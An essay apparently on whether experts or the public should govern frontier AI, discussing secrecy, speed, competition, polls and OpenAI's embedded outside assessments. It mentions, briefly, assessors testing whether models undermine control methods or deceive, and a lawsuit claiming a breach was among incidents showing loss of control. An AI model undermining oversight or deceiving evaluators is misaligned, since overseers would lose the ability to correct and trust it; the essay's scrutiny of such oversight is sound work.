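A defender of expert control can argue that AI differs from dams and bus routes because the details are too dangerous to publish, events move too fast for parliaments, the subject is too hard for most people, and everyone has the same interest in surviving. Each of these points has some force.

The argument from secrecy holds for technical details. If OpenAI had published Astra's zero-days before anyone fixed them, criminals could have used them within hours. But people don't need to see attack code to discuss whether faster repairs for some are worth greater danger for others, just as they could debate nuclear power without seeing reactor plans. When a decision depends on secret facts, a legislature can appoint people with security clearance to examine them.

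Companies also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to danger. OpenAI's framework lets it shorten its public reports to protect "intellectual property or safety". Its agreement with one group of assessors lets it withhold information because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Of these three reasons, only security risks fall under the argument from danger. Habermas had already complained in 1964 that governments, which had no commercial motive for secrecy, hid research from the people who most needed to discuss it.

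The need to act quickly is a better argument, and Lübbe would have recognised it, since waiting is also a decision. No parliament could have held hearings on Astra in 27 days. During an attack like the one on Hugging Face, somebody has to shut down the servers at once, without consulting anyone. Democracies already give firefighters and central bankers this kind of power and examine afterwards how they used it.

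Decisions about the limits are less urgent. OpenAI published its definition of Critical in April 2025, about 16 months before it suspected that a model had reached that level. In that time, a legislature could have debated what should happen when a model did. OpenAI also showed that it partly controls the pace when it paused training for two weeks.

Much of the remaining pressure comes from competitors. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, say publicly what it is doing, and stay more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, each company is constrained by what other companies decide, and a single firm can do little about this. A government could remove the constraint by binding all the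 firms in its territory, and several governments together could do so for most of the world.

Few citizens can judge whether an attack on an operating system is new, and it would be foolish for them to vote on it. But experts are struggling too. Two members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face breach with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones reports that they spent six days on site and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". If even specialists are this unsure, more of them should be allowed to investigate, rather than leaving the judgment to a small group inside one company.

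A more ambitious version of the argument holds that some people are also better at practical questions. Holst and Molander defend a modest form of this, arguing that someone with knowledge of ethical theory and time to think may reach well-founded conclusions more often than someone with neither. They add that such a person has no higher moral status and may not behave any better. Habermas can accept this much. A philosopher can show the public that two of its goals conflict, or that a principle has consequences few people would like. But she does not know what a nurse would give up for a safer hospital until the nurse tells her, and knowing more ethics does not authorise her to choose for the nurse.

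The argument from survival is the most fundamental, because it leaves no practical question at all. If everyone wants humanity to survive, the goal is already given and only the means remain to be found. Habermas described this move in 1963, writing about planners who valued holding out against an opponent above everything else.

People who want to survive must still decide which risks to take. Everyone who drives to work accepts a small chance of dying on the way. AI companies make a similar choice when they release a model that could do severe harm, since they would not release it if avoiding that harm were their only aim. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, point out that doing without AI has drawbacks too, for instance in the search for new drugs. They want the people affected to decide for themselves how much error to accept and how to rank their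 goals.

A hypothetical case shows how much remains to be decided. Suppose a new model would speed up a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, but the model has a tiny chance of killing everyone. Delaying its release by a year would let engineers make it safer. If the delay lowered the risk by 1 in 10,000, it would save an average of 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people, so waiting would be better. If it lowered the risk by only 1 in 100,000, it would save an average of 80,000, so an immediate release would save more. The two options would save the same number on average if the delay lowered the risk by 1 in 80,000.

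Nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe this precisely. Even with exact figures, the calculation assumes that people should count only expected deaths among those now alive. Someone who cares about future generations would give extinction far more weight. A patient waiting for the treatment might accept a risk that her healthy neighbour would refuse but would also have to bear. Others may think it wrong to gamble with the lives of people who never agreed, whatever the average outcome. Experts can improve the estimates and have good reason to insist that the public look at them, but the people who will live with the result should decide how to weigh them.

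### What people say in polls

Existing polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, 9 per cent chose speed, and the rest were unsure.

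In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts based in the United States. Majorities of both the public (58 per cent) and the experts (56 per cent) worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. But 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with only 17 per cent of the public.

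This gap matters for who should decide. Experts and citizens might agree on the size of a risk, and even that the state should limit it, but disagree about whether they get anything worthwhile in return. If experts decide, they will tend to count benefits that most people doubt. They may be right about those benefits, since they know the technology better. But they should then have to persuade the public, which they have not done so far.

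Trump's remark about guardrails is far from the majority view in the Gallup poll. The voluntary accord is closer, though people who want the government to maintain rules probably want rules that a company cannot simply drop. The European law fits the American answers better than American policy does, but these polls did not measure what Europeans want.

Neither survey supports a much stronger conclusion than this. Both took place before the Hugging Face breach and the release of Astra. Gallup did not specify how much slower AI would develop, and a respondent who would accept a delay of six months might not accept one of ten years. Pew's experts were active in AI research and its conferences, and may not think like the executives who approve a release. The respondents also answered without hearing anyone else's reasons. A poll can show that officials no longer agree with the public, but an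 official who simply carried out its result would still be skipping the discussion.

### Holding experts to account

Citizens must rely on experts even if they set the goals themselves, and they usually cannot tell good technical judgements from bad ones. Holst and Molander consider this the central problem and propose three groups of mechanisms to address it. The first governs how experts behave, the second exposes their judgements to review, and the third improves the conditions under which they work.

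Holst and Molander's rules about experts' behaviour include reviewing their past performance and excluding people with a stake in the result. OpenAI has begun to apply such rules to the outside assessors it invites in. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November 2026, includes protocols on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods" for them. But the Safety Advisory Group, which makes the recommendation that counts, consists of the company's own leaders. They may be scrupulous, but their employer earns money when it releases a model. A public agency that strictly applied the rule against having a stake in the result would have to exclude all of them.

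AI governance has now made some progress on the review of judgements. Four organisations have agreed to work inside OpenAI and will publish findings. ITPro quotes OpenAI as promising access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organisation's plans.

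| Assessor | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the methods for controlling them | Six people for four months |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

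The terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If someone not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

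Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, concludes that an assessment is not independent if the company under review sets its terms. Mowshowitz is kinder and probably fairer. He welcomes the assessments because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he insists that they do not fulfil the pledge. One clause supports his kinder view by allowing Apollo Research to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its report will at least learn what it could not examine. Holst and Molander similarly stress that experts should have to state what they do not know.

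People who reason alone look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and a like-minded group can make this worse. Holst and Molander therefore want teams from several disciplines, with some members analysing facts and others analysing values. The four assessors use different methods, which helps, but all of them study how AI models behave. None has the job of considering how a hospital administrator or a trade unionist would judge the risk. The assessors can tell OpenAI whether its monitoring works, but nobody in the arrangement examines whether "sufficiently" was the right standard.

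The European Commission has had guidelines for its own use of experts since 2002, and Holst and Molander treat them as an example of good practice, at least on paper. Under the guidelines, experts should state their evidence and any remaining doubts. Departments should record how they chose the experts, and include dissenting views and practical experience along with academic knowledge. A regulator could require much the same of AI companies without learning any dangerous secrets.

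Holst and Molander also discuss how laypeople can take part, whether by contributing their own knowledge, seeing what the experts know, questioning them, or influencing who gets chosen. Officials can also select experts who represent different groups. Published reports will give the public some of what the assessors learn, but the other forms of participation are largely missing from the governance of frontier AI. OpenAI, for example, picked its own assessors. A parliament could start by appointing one of the assessors and calling the whole team to a public hearing.

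Holst and Molander acknowledge that more participation is not always better. Laypeople may press arguments that experts have already refuted, and specialists may be more guarded in public than among colleagues. For AI, this is a reason to let assessors work in private and then question them in public, but it does not justify keeping their conclusions inside the company.

All of these mechanisms are weak if the company can end them when they become inconvenient. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. He has yet to prove it. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its employees testify, while the assessors depend on what the company has agreed to show them.
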